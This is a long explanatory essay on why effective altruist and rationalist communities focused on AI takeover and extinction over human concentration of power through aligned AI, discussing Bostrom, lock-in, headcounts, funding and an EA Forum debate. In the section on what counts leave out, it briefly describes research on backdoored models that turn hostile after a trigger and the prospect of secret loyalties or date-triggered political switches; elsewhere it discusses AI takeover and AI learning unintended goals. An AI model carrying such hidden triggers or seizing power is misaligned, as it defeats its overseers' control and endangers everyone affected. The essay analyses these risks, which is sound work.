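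The essay opens by calling arguments about an AI's goals "easy, fun, and distracting", because a designer's intentions make no difference until somebody solves the technical problem. Yudkowsky still took the question of goals seriously. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he repeated that responsible builders don't give an AI their own favourite values, and called this the first, middle and last thing he says about friendly AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, recommends it only to people extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals. Less confident builders would have to start with a simpler task, which somebody would need to choose.

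Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, brought these ideas to a much wider audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Most of the book is about how a superintelligent AI might arise and how people could control it. Bostrom also discusses Yudkowsky's proposal, the possibility that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, and the fall in wages once machines can do every job.

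Bostrom's main answer to who should benefit is a "common good principle". According to *Superintelligence 28*, a LessWrong reading group's summary of his section on collaboration, this means developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The section fills 11 of about 320 pages in one edition. Bostrom saw an advantage in agreeing to the principle early, while nobody knew who would otherwise gain most, but he recognised that agreement would be hard to reach before people thought the project important.

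Bostrom's chapter on control is about a different problem. John Danaher explains in a series of posts for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Bostrom treats control as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose interests may differ. The developers might cheat the project's sponsor, and the AI might act against the whole project. Bostrom considered cheating by developers a familiar problem and concentrated on the AI. Neither problem arises when the developers and the AI are perfectly loyal to the sponsor, even if the sponsor uses them against everyone else.

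In 2017, many AI researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which say that superintelligence should benefit all humanity and not just one state or organisation. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". *Public policy and superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) names four kinds of consideration that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Allocation concerns who gets what, and process concerns how people make the decisions.

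Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, also from 2020, describes three kinds of permanent dystopia. In an undesired dystopia, which resembles gradual disempowerment, people dislike their society but can't coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia, which resembles extreme power concentration, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have, but "they are misguided", as Ord puts it in a passage quoted in *What is lock in*. Ord's categories therefore cover both of the futures that might follow successful alignment. But his table of risks for the next hundred years, which puts the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, has no separate entry for dystopia.

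In 2022, Benjamin Hilton wrote 80,000 Hours' main profile of AI risk, which he called the organisation's longest and most in-depth. He put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at around 10%, counting both extinction and "permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity" as existential. In his summary, he accepted that people might cause harm deliberately, for example with AI that worsens geopolitical conflict. He also warned briefly in the full profile that AI could strengthen totalitarian governments. But in the summary he didn't discuss who would control an aligned AI, and he mentioned companies and governments mainly as organisations that could reduce the risk.

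In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) examine how long an institution with aligned AI could keep power. They argue that it could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. To do this, it would have to preserve those values, act on them faithfully, and defend itself.

Preserving the values is the easiest part, because a computer can store several copies of the same information and go with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error in the same place, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. AI systems could also do the institution's work. When unsure what its founders would have wanted, they could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask it. An institution that already dominated the world could run enough loyal AI systems to watch for anyone building a rival.

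Past regimes have fallen to invasion, changed course when a leader died, or lost the support of their own soldiers. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could remove all these sources of change, though invasion would stop being a threat only under something like a world government. They mention an analysis that found the average dictator would rule for only about four more years if nobody aged. Immortality would therefore do little to keep a ruler in power unless machines also replaced the supporters who could turn on him.

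*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about whether lock-in is feasible, and spends only about three pages on whether it would be good or likely. In the main example, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a permanent institution. Finnveden and colleagues add that a smaller group could make its power steadily more secure in a similar way, and that the same methods could protect democracy or basic rights. They do not specify who would be in charge.

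All these writers saw that somebody would have to choose an aligned AI's goals. They mostly offered principles for choosing well, and wrote much less about how to stop someone who ignored those principles. How to stop such a person became a separate subject only in the mid-2020s.

### People and money

Headcounts show a similar difference. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gives figures for both kinds of work in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. The table compares them with two other estimates.

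| Source | Kind of work | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton, 2022 | Technical research, strategy and advocacy to prevent an AI-related existential catastrophe | About 300 (90% interval: 100 to 1,500) |
| Todd, after mid-2025 | Research on AI alignment and control | About 1,000 |
| Todd, after mid-2025 | Direct work on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power | "Tens" |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Work on reducing the risk of AI-enabled power concentration | A few dozen, fewer of them full-time |

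Todd gave both figures at the same time, so they can be used for a rough ratio. If "tens" means 20 to 90, there are between 11 and 50 alignment researchers for every person who works directly on concentrated power. The gap between all work on AI takeover and all work on concentrated power is probably larger, because Todd's 1,000 leaves out people who work on policy. His low figure agrees with the one from 80,000 Hours, but the two may not be independent, since he helped to build the organisation.

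The growth of alignment research is harder to estimate. Hilton thought that about two-thirds of his 300 people, or 200, did technical work, so Todd's figure of 1,000 would mean fivefold growth in a few years. But Hilton's interval is so wide that there may have been little growth at all. His estimate also depends on a strict definition, which excludes the time he spent writing the profile and, as he told a reader of his post, anyone still training for the field.

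Less is known about funding. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public round of grants, totalling $4 million, for work on AI-enabled power concentration, and said that more money was available privately. The $4 million would pay 20 researchers for a year at $200,000 each, including overheads.

For comparison, Hilton estimated that people spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI. The ratio of the two figures doesn't measure how much more money AI takeover gets, because the $50 million is a year's total spending on a whole field, while the $4 million is for a single programme announced some years later, and nobody has published the private total.

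### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In the first half of 2025, researchers published *Gradual Disempowerment*, *The Intelligence Curse* and Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. Each gave a full-length version of an argument that people had mostly made in essays and forum posts.

Two profiles from 80,000 Hours show how quickly the subject became more prominent. One, *AI-enabled power grabs* (April 2025), is a short page based largely on the coups report. It describes a company that uses its own AI to take over, a military coup, and a political leader who uses AI to suppress opponents. It lists some safeguards and calls for much more research, but gives no priority rating or estimate of how many people work on the problem.

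By December 2025, a much longer profile had replaced it. The new one also covers wealth and damage to public understanding, answers five objections to working on the problem, and carries the rating "highest priority". In eight months, 80,000 Hours had gone from introducing the subject to ranking it among the most pressing problems in the world. The evidence behind this change is still thin. Both profiles are labelled "exploratory", and in the new one 80,000 Hours admits that nobody knows yet what works, because so few people have tried anything.

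Todd's article also gives more space to loss of control than to concentrated power. He sets out four reasons why people might lose control of advanced AI, with examples of each, and covers concentrated power in a few paragraphs. He lists gradual disempowerment among problems that may be "weirder" still, and asks which of these might be where AI safety was in 2015, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

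Forethought has become a centre for this work. It sought donations for research on preventing coups, and it runs a form for readers of the 80,000 Hours profile who want to help. It can sometimes arrange funding or a mentor for them. The profile also lists Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation as having studied the problem or shown interest in it. Apollo and Redwood are better known for research on misaligned AI.

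The grantmaker at Coefficient who rated concentrated human power as at least as great a risk as AI takeover hoped to see ten times as many people doing useful work on concentrated power by 2027. That would mean a few hundred people, still fewer than Todd's count of alignment researchers. The grantmaker expected the first 50 or so to struggle because they would need to work out what the problem was before they could do much about it. People with plans for working on it were invited to apply for money to change careers.

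In September 2026, OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team launched its blog. The team was founded on the idea that concentration of power is the most serious category of AI risk in the long run. That goes further than 80,000 Hours, which still ranks AI takeover first. Dean Ball, who leads the team, says it will study how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency as AI transforms it. He wants laws to favour individuals and small organisations where possible, and he wants an AI's high-stakes actions to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation without ending anonymous use. He plans to publish papers, videos and podcasts as well as essays.

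Ball describes the team as small, but even ten people would noticeably enlarge a field of a few dozen. The team works for one of the companies whose power is in question. It may learn things outsiders can't, such as how executives use the company's most capable models, but it may find it hard to recommend limits on its own employer. So far it has mainly published principles, and one test will be whether it proposes any rules that would make OpenAI lose money or control.

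### What the counts leave out

Some alignment research also protects against concentrated power. For example, researchers at Anthropic trained models that behaved normally until they saw a trigger and then became hostile, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. 80,000 Hours points out that somebody might be able to install a secret loyalty in a similar way, although the research wasn't designed to study secret loyalties. Todd describes an experiment in which a model wrote secure code until a certain date and faulty code afterwards. He suggests that a similar technique could make an AI switch its political loyalties on a chosen date.

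A researcher who learns to detect such behaviour makes both an AI takeover and a human coup harder, but a headcount will probably include her only under alignment. Suppose that 1,000 people work on alignment and 40 on concentrated power, a ratio of 25 to 1. If the work of 100 of the alignment researchers also helps prevent concentrated power, then 140 people are working on that problem, and the ratio falls to about 7 to 1. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much the ratio depends on how people whose work serves both aims are counted.

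Not all safety work helps in this way. Training an AI to follow instructions more reliably helps prevent an AI takeover, but it doesn't limit who gives the instructions. 80,000 Hours says that better security at AI companies would concentrate power somewhat by slowing the spread of capable AI to other organisations, but would also make it harder for an insider to tamper with a model. It expects better security to reduce the concentration of power overall.

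The counts also leave out nearly everyone who works against concentrated power without mentioning AI, including competition regulators, election officials, constitutional lawyers, investigative journalists and democracy campaigners. The US Federal Trade Commission alone had more than 1,000 staff in 2024, although many worked on consumer protection. If the counts included all these people, work on concentrated power would look much larger than work on alignment.

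Whether competition lawyers and election officials should count as working on AI and concentrated power depends on how power becomes concentrated. The lawyers could block a merger between two AI companies, and the officials could refuse to falsify a result. But few of them have any reason to ask whom a military AI would obey, or how a government would treat its citizens if it no longer needed their taxes, so specialists are scarce on the new questions. Institutions that existed before AI would still have to enforce whatever the specialists recommended, and some have already become involved. In March 2026, for example, a judge blocked the American government's measures against Anthropic, but counts of people working on the problem don't include that judge.

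## Why extinction has come first

Effective altruists and rationalists have usually defended their emphasis on extinction by arguing that it would be worse than an oligarchy, that alignment has to come before politics, or that work against concentrated power could backfire. Critics outside these communities more often attribute the emphasis to money, self-interest and temperament. Both could be right, because people can have selfish motives for accepting a good argument.

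### How bad an oligarchy would be

*Announcing*, the post that opened a 2025 debate on the EA Forum, quotes Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Permanent oligarchy can be an existential disaster, so the rule covers it in principle. But because the rule has only two categories, disasters and okay outcomes, people can easily count a comfortable oligarchy as okay and give it no more thought.

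Longtermists can make a finer comparison by giving each future a value. For example, extinction could be worth 0, a good but imperfect future 0.5, and the best feasible future 1. Preventing extinction then gains 0.5 if it leads to the good but imperfect future. The gain from preventing an oligarchy depends on how good or bad the oligarchy would have been.

| Value of the oligarchy | Gain from preventing it | Cut in oligarchy risk worth as much as a one-point cut in extinction risk |
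|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 points |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.1 points |
| −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 points |

An oligarchy worth 0.3 might have generous rulers who leave everyone else free and comfortable. One worth −0.2 contains so much suffering that extinction would be better. Reducing the risk of extinction deserves priority over reducing the risk of the generous oligarchy, unless the risk of oligarchy is at least two and a half times as easy to reduce.

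This comparison overstates the value of preventing extinction, because it assumes that humanity will have a good future if it survives. Suppose a surviving humanity has a 40% chance of ending up in the oligarchy worth 0.05. Survival is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. Preventing extinction therefore gains 0.32, while preventing the oligarchy still gains 0.45, even though the oligarchy is slightly better than extinction.

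MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, makes a more general argument of this kind. He separates *surviving*, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, from *flourishing*, how good the future is if we avoid one. For illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that the future will then be 10% as good as it could be. Raising the chance of survival to 100% would add 2% of the best feasible future's value in expectation (20% × 10%). Making the future as good as it could be if humanity survives would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much.

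If S is the chance of surviving and F is the value of the future given survival, the ratio is

S(1 − F) ÷ (1 − S)F

The result depends heavily on F. With S at 80% and F at 60%, the ratio is less than 3. With S at 50% and F at 60%, it is two-thirds, so survival offers the larger gain. MacAskill's figure for F is low because he thinks a society most people would call utopia might still fall far short of the best one possible. Someone who would be satisfied with such a society has less reason to focus on anything beyond survival.

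The factor of 36 also doesn't measure how much worse oligarchy is than extinction. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that MacAskill counts rule by a valueless superintelligence as failing to survive, even if people live through it. Flourishing covers far more than who holds power, and preventing human concentration of power is one of several projects he suggests for improving it, along with giving AI good values and deciding who may use outer space. Because progress on flourishing may be much harder, he claims only that working on it is about as important as working on survival.

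Some members of these communities think an oligarchy could be quite acceptable. 80,000 Hours considers the possibility that there would be abundance, that the rulers would be too secure to need repression, and that they would be unusually capable and well-meaning, perhaps having taken power reluctantly to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI. One commenter on *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* thinks power mostly frees people to do what they already wanted to do, and gives Bill Gates as an example of a billionaire who tries to help.

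80,000 Hours doesn't find these arguments very convincing. A person willing to seize power is likely to have other bad traits, and a secure ruler may still torture people out of spite or fanaticism. Even kind rulers might never question their own moral views. If the Victorians had made their opinions permanent, their blind spots would have lasted too. This last point matters most to longtermists, because it applies even to an oligarchy in which everybody is comfortable.

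A bad enough human ruler might be even worse than a misaligned AI. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, starts by observing that current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He attributes this to their training. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness when it benefited them, while developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it more closely than any society watches its members.

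But the comparison has to be between an AI that would seize power and a human who would, and both are probably worse than average. If an AI took over, its training must have failed badly, though it might have learned good values without learning not to seize power in pursuit of them. A person who took over would probably be self-obsessed, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. He leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, but he calls his article a rough note. He also sees a serious weakness in the argument, which is that future models may get most of their later training from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness, so they could come to want things that have little value for people.

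Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* pointed out this weakness. One noted that AI systems trained by reward routinely learn goals their trainers never intended, and argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals might well kill everyone. Another said the article's own arguments had left them thinking human takeover would be better on average, though with a lot of uncertainty. These objections don't show that human rule would be good, but they seem stronger than the original case, which relies heavily on how chatbots behave while they have little power.

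These readers also disagreed about whether the community had neglected the question. One called it a "blind spot" and said people tend to ask what would make the future go really well by their own standards. In this reader's view, the answer probably involves humans controlling AI, but that is little evidence of how an average future under human control would go. Another reader denied this, saying that people had often discussed the subject at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering, and that various LessWrong members had considered it and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

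### A week of voting on the EA Forum

The EA Forum held a debate on these priorities from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users placed their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the statement that lowering the risk of "our extinction" is a better use of extra effort than improving the futures in which we survive. The statement applied "on the margin", so users had to consider where one more talented person or uncommitted funder would do the most good. MacAskill and other guests answered questions during the week.

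The organisers' definitions affect what the debate shows about oligarchy. *Announcing* defined "our" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AI, so if conscious AI systems killed every human and then lived good lives, that wouldn't count as extinction. The side of improving the future included work to prevent rule by an immortal dictator, but also work against permanent poverty and mass suffering. A vote for that side therefore wasn't necessarily a vote for work on concentrated power.

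People who voted differently sometimes agreed about the facts. In the week's *Discussion Thread*, one voter thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention but voted against the statement, because an AI that replaced humanity would still be intelligent life from Earth. Another ignored this unusual definition of extinction and voted for the statement. A commenter under *Announcing* put the chance that AI takeover would kill nearly all humans within a century at about a third. This person's vote depended on whether the other two-thirds counted as extinction.

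That commenter also ranked the possible futures from best to worst: democratic human control, a human dictator, extinction, and misaligned AI takeover. The commenter considered takeover worse than Earth being wiped out completely because aliens might then colonise the same region of space, and their values might be closer to ours than a misaligned AI's would be. Since extinction isn't the worst outcome on this ranking, "extinction first" is a misleading name for the commenter's priorities.

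The most common practical reason for putting extinction first was tractability (how much difference extra work would make). Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that efforts to improve the long-term future have little evidence behind them, and that measures that would work across many possible futures are hard to find. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond ensuring it exists, because ideals that seemed unobjectionable a century ago look bad today. Almost everybody can agree on avoiding extinction, but any particular picture of a good society will have opponents.

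This is a good argument against designing the future in detail, but a weaker one against preventing an oligarchy. People can agree that ten people shouldn't choose a society for everyone else without agreeing on which society is ideal. MacAskill also warns against committing to any particular vision, and would rather aim for a state he calls "viatopia", in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions after careful reflection.

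Others in the thread thought extinction might deserve less attention for very different reasons. Some expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness, so they saw little value in prolonging it. One voter had come to think that alignment is easy and governance hard, and feared that governments or companies would use obedient AI to lock people into a dystopia. This fear is close to the expectation that aligned AI will leave most people without power.

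One forum member, jackva, objected to the debate itself, arguing that settling it would change little because few projects clearly serve only one of the two goals. jackva also warned that publicly weighing extinction against other aims could alienate almost everyone outside the movement. The point about overlap is fair for research such as checking AI for hidden loyalties. But a donor choosing between a project on safe training methods and one on laws for military AI would still have to weigh the two goals in some way.

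### Alignment before politics

If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference who was supposed to control it. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* warns about what happens after alignment, but it accepts this reasoning and says the communities have "rightly focused" on alignment because humanity will almost certainly go extinct without it. For the same reason, Yudkowsky complained in 2004 that arguments about an AI's goals were a distraction.

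The numbers used earlier show when this makes sense. Suppose a future with misaligned AI is worth 0, and one with aligned AI is worth 0.32 on average because of the 40% risk of oligarchy. Raising the chance of alignment by ten percentage points adds 0.032 to the expected value. Lowering the risk of oligarchy from 40% to 30% adds 0.045 only if alignment succeeds, so the expected gain is 0.045 × *a*, where *a* is the chance of alignment.

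For someone who gives alignment a 10% chance, the gain from the other kind of work is 0.0045, about a seventh of the 0.032 gained from alignment work. For someone who gives it a 90% chance, the gain is 0.0405, which is larger than the gain from alignment work. The two gains are equal when *a* is about 71%, provided that both kinds of work are equally easy. Researchers at MIRI, who are very pessimistic about alignment, can therefore put alignment work first even if they distrust the people in charge.

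However, this calculation leaves out timing. Work on who controls AI might be useful only before alignment succeeds, because once it does, the controllers may already be in place. OpenAI once capped its early investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* criticized the company for not saying who would get any profits above that cap. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the cap. This made it harder to reopen the question of who would receive an enormous fortune from AGI, before anyone had solved alignment.

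Training also shapes an AI's loyalties, so developers have to decide whose orders a system should follow while they are still building it. The American military's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 concerned limits on a model that was already in use. If governments settle such disputes one contract at a time, they may establish customs for military AI years before the technology can replace an army.

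The delay between alignment and overwhelming power also matters. If it lasted five years, legislators could wait to see whether alignment succeeded before writing rules for the aligned systems, but if an intelligence explosion cut it to two months, they would need to have the rules in place beforehand. People who expect very fast progress often give it as a reason to put alignment first, but it is also a reason to start the political work early.

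Some effective altruists and rationalists thought other people would deal with the politics. One commenter under *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* says the danger is basically misuse, which people don't need persuading to take seriously and society is already working on. Effective altruists look for problems that others neglect, and this one seemed less urgent to them because courts, newspapers and political parties could work on it.

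A similar disagreement came up in the *Discussion Thread*. One person pointed out that almost every political movement tries to steer humanity in a better direction. Someone replied that most of them assume the world will keep working much as it has for the past 50 years, and that few people think about how to live through the arrival of AGI. The reply is persuasive about the new questions, such as whom an automated army should obey. These communities took a long time to notice that traditional institutions weren't asking those questions.

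### Fewer competitors, safer AI

Some effective altruists and rationalists see some concentration of power as a safety measure. A single developer wouldn't have to cut corners to stay ahead of rivals. 80,000 Hours adds that war between great powers would be impossible if one country held all the power, and that terrorists would find it harder to get dangerous weapons if only one organisation had AI capable of designing them.

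The argument about weapons is the hardest to answer. Suppose a superintelligent system could help almost anyone design a cheap weapon capable of killing millions of people. An attacker would need only one such weapon to work, so defenders would need protection against all of them. Nuclear deterrence has depended on a few governments that want to survive, so deterrence might fail if thousands of groups could make comparable threats. Inspectors could watch laboratories and ingredients, but that might take as much surveillance as controlling the AI would. Somebody might therefore have to keep most people from getting the strongest systems, and whoever did that would need great power.

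In principle, the number of powerful AI systems could be limited while many people still share control over them. A country usually has one army, but an elected parliament can control its budget and remove the government that commands it. Legislatures, courts and several governments could similarly oversee a few AI systems. Some danger would remain, because the people who run the systems from day to day would be in the best position to take them over.

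80,000 Hours also doubts that concentrating power is the only way to reduce these risks, and suggests regulation, agreements between countries and better alignment techniques. Trying to concentrate power could make the risks worse before anyone succeeds, because competitors have a stronger reason to hurry and take chances with safety if the winner will rule the others. The case for centralisation is therefore much stronger when there is already a single careful developer than when several are competing to become the only one.

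Some effective altruists and rationalists would prefer to halt the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. The idea is appealing because a halt could prevent an AI takeover and also deny would-be rulers their most powerful tool, removing the apparent need to choose between the two problems. But a dictator might need much less than superintelligence. If AI that is only as capable as a person could replace soldiers and officials, the halt would have to begin before anyone built that. Somebody would also have to enforce the halt, perhaps for decades, and an agency able to detect every secret training project in the world would need oversight.

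A halt that ended as soon as alignment was solved would also not settle who controls AI. Legislators could use the time to write rules for military AI or to give the public a share in AI companies. If they didn't, the same few companies and governments would resume development from the same position, with AI that reliably obeyed them.

### Warnings that backfire

Work to prevent concentrated power could also help bring it about. 80,000 Hours worries that this work could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power, and that publicity would provoke opposition from the people who stand to gain. For these reasons, it tries to use less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". It also recommends work that a would-be dictator can't easily use, such as auditing AI systems, over detailed studies of how to carry out a takeover.

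OpenAI's early history gives some support to the fear of a scramble. In 2017, two of its founders wrote to Elon Musk that the organisation's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". The founders shared Musk's worry about the head of Google DeepMind, but they also feared that Musk's plan for OpenAI would let him become a dictator. Concern about one powerful company was among the reasons for building up a second, and Musk later founded a third. The result was more competition, which is good if the main fear is monopoly but bad if racing makes AI unsafe.

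Heads of government probably don't need a careers website to give them ideas about using AI to gain power. Leaders have tried to secure personally loyal forces for as long as there have been armies, and science fiction has long linked obedient robots with political power. A precise method for hiding a loyalty in an AI would be riskier to publish. The risk of backfire is a reason to be careful about what to publish and to keep inexperienced people from acting rashly, but it is a weak reason to avoid the subject altogether. The communities warned about superintelligence even though those warnings also helped to convince ambitious people that it was worth building.

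### Money, self-interest and temperament

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of effective altruism's harshest critics, considers the movement a dangerous cult. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) described Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" and predicted that its sale of shares to the public would bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres's examples of the movement's closeness to wealth include Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader who followed MacAskill's advice to earn money for charity and later went to prison for fraud, and a country house near Oxford that an effective altruist organisation bought for meetings.

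Effective altruism's major funders do have ties to AI companies. Coefficient gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, and Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of work on existential risk, were early investors in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic before they collapsed. But Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism".

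These ties can't explain how the emphasis on extinction began, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about extinction long before Anthropic existed. They might help to explain why it lasted. An AI company has a commercial reason to fund alignment research, since it can sell a model that follows instructions more reliably, but it has no such reason to fund research on how to restrain its chief executive. One voter in the EA Forum's *Discussion Thread* was uneasy that so much of the movement's money comes from very rich people, many of whom are concerned about extinction. Such donors may have less reason to worry about an oligarchy, which might not harm them, than about extinction, which would kill them too.

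The best reply is that the organisations closest to this money have named AI executives as possible dictators, Forethought in its report on coups and 80,000 Hours in its story about Apex AI. Coefficient has also offered money to people who want to move into the subject. A movement trying to protect its friends in the industry would have little reason to do these things, but nearly all of this work dates from 2025 or later, so it is weaker evidence about earlier years.

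Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, academics who had worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, made a more measured criticism in 2021. They argued that the field had based its idea of existential risk on a narrow set of beliefs about technology and the value of the far future, which few people outside the field share. They wanted the public to have more influence over which risks researchers study and how. They also said that some colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing, mostly for fear of offending funders. This is direct testimony that concern about funding can discourage criticism in the field, but it doesn't show that anyone set aside research on oligarchy for the same reason.

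A less flattering explanation is that members expect to be among the winners. Many of them work in AI or know people who do, and some own shares in the leading companies. But nobody has shown that people with more to gain worry less about concentrated power, so for now this is conjecture. The explanation also fits extreme concentration poorly, because if fewer than 25 people ended up in charge, almost everyone who has ever posted on the EA Forum would be among the losers, including most of Anthropic's early employees. In a milder and more believable version, people who picture humans in control of AI may imagine humans with values much like their own. The LessWrong reader who saw a "blind spot" was describing something similar.

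There is better evidence that these communities dislike partisan politics. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" warned that people reason badly about subjects on which they have taken sides, and LessWrong has long discouraged arguments about current politics. 80,000 Hours still introduces its scenario about a captured government by saying that it has no real people or companies in mind. This caution is reasonable, because an organisation that called one party's leader a future dictator would lose readers and allies in that party. But anyone who studies how a particular president might use AI has to discuss that president, and a community that avoids doing so will be more comfortable discussing misaligned AI.

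A preference for technical problems would have a similar effect. Many members trained in computer science or mathematics, and an alignment experiment can give them a clear result within weeks, while it may take years to learn whether a new law has restrained anyone. This preference could explain the large number of alignment researchers, but so could the reason members give, equally well, that extra work makes the most difference in alignment. The preference also can't be the whole explanation, because hundreds of members work on policy. One way to separate the two explanations would be to offer researchers equally secure and well-paid jobs on either problem and see how many moved. Coefficient's funding for career changes may eventually provide a rough version of that test.
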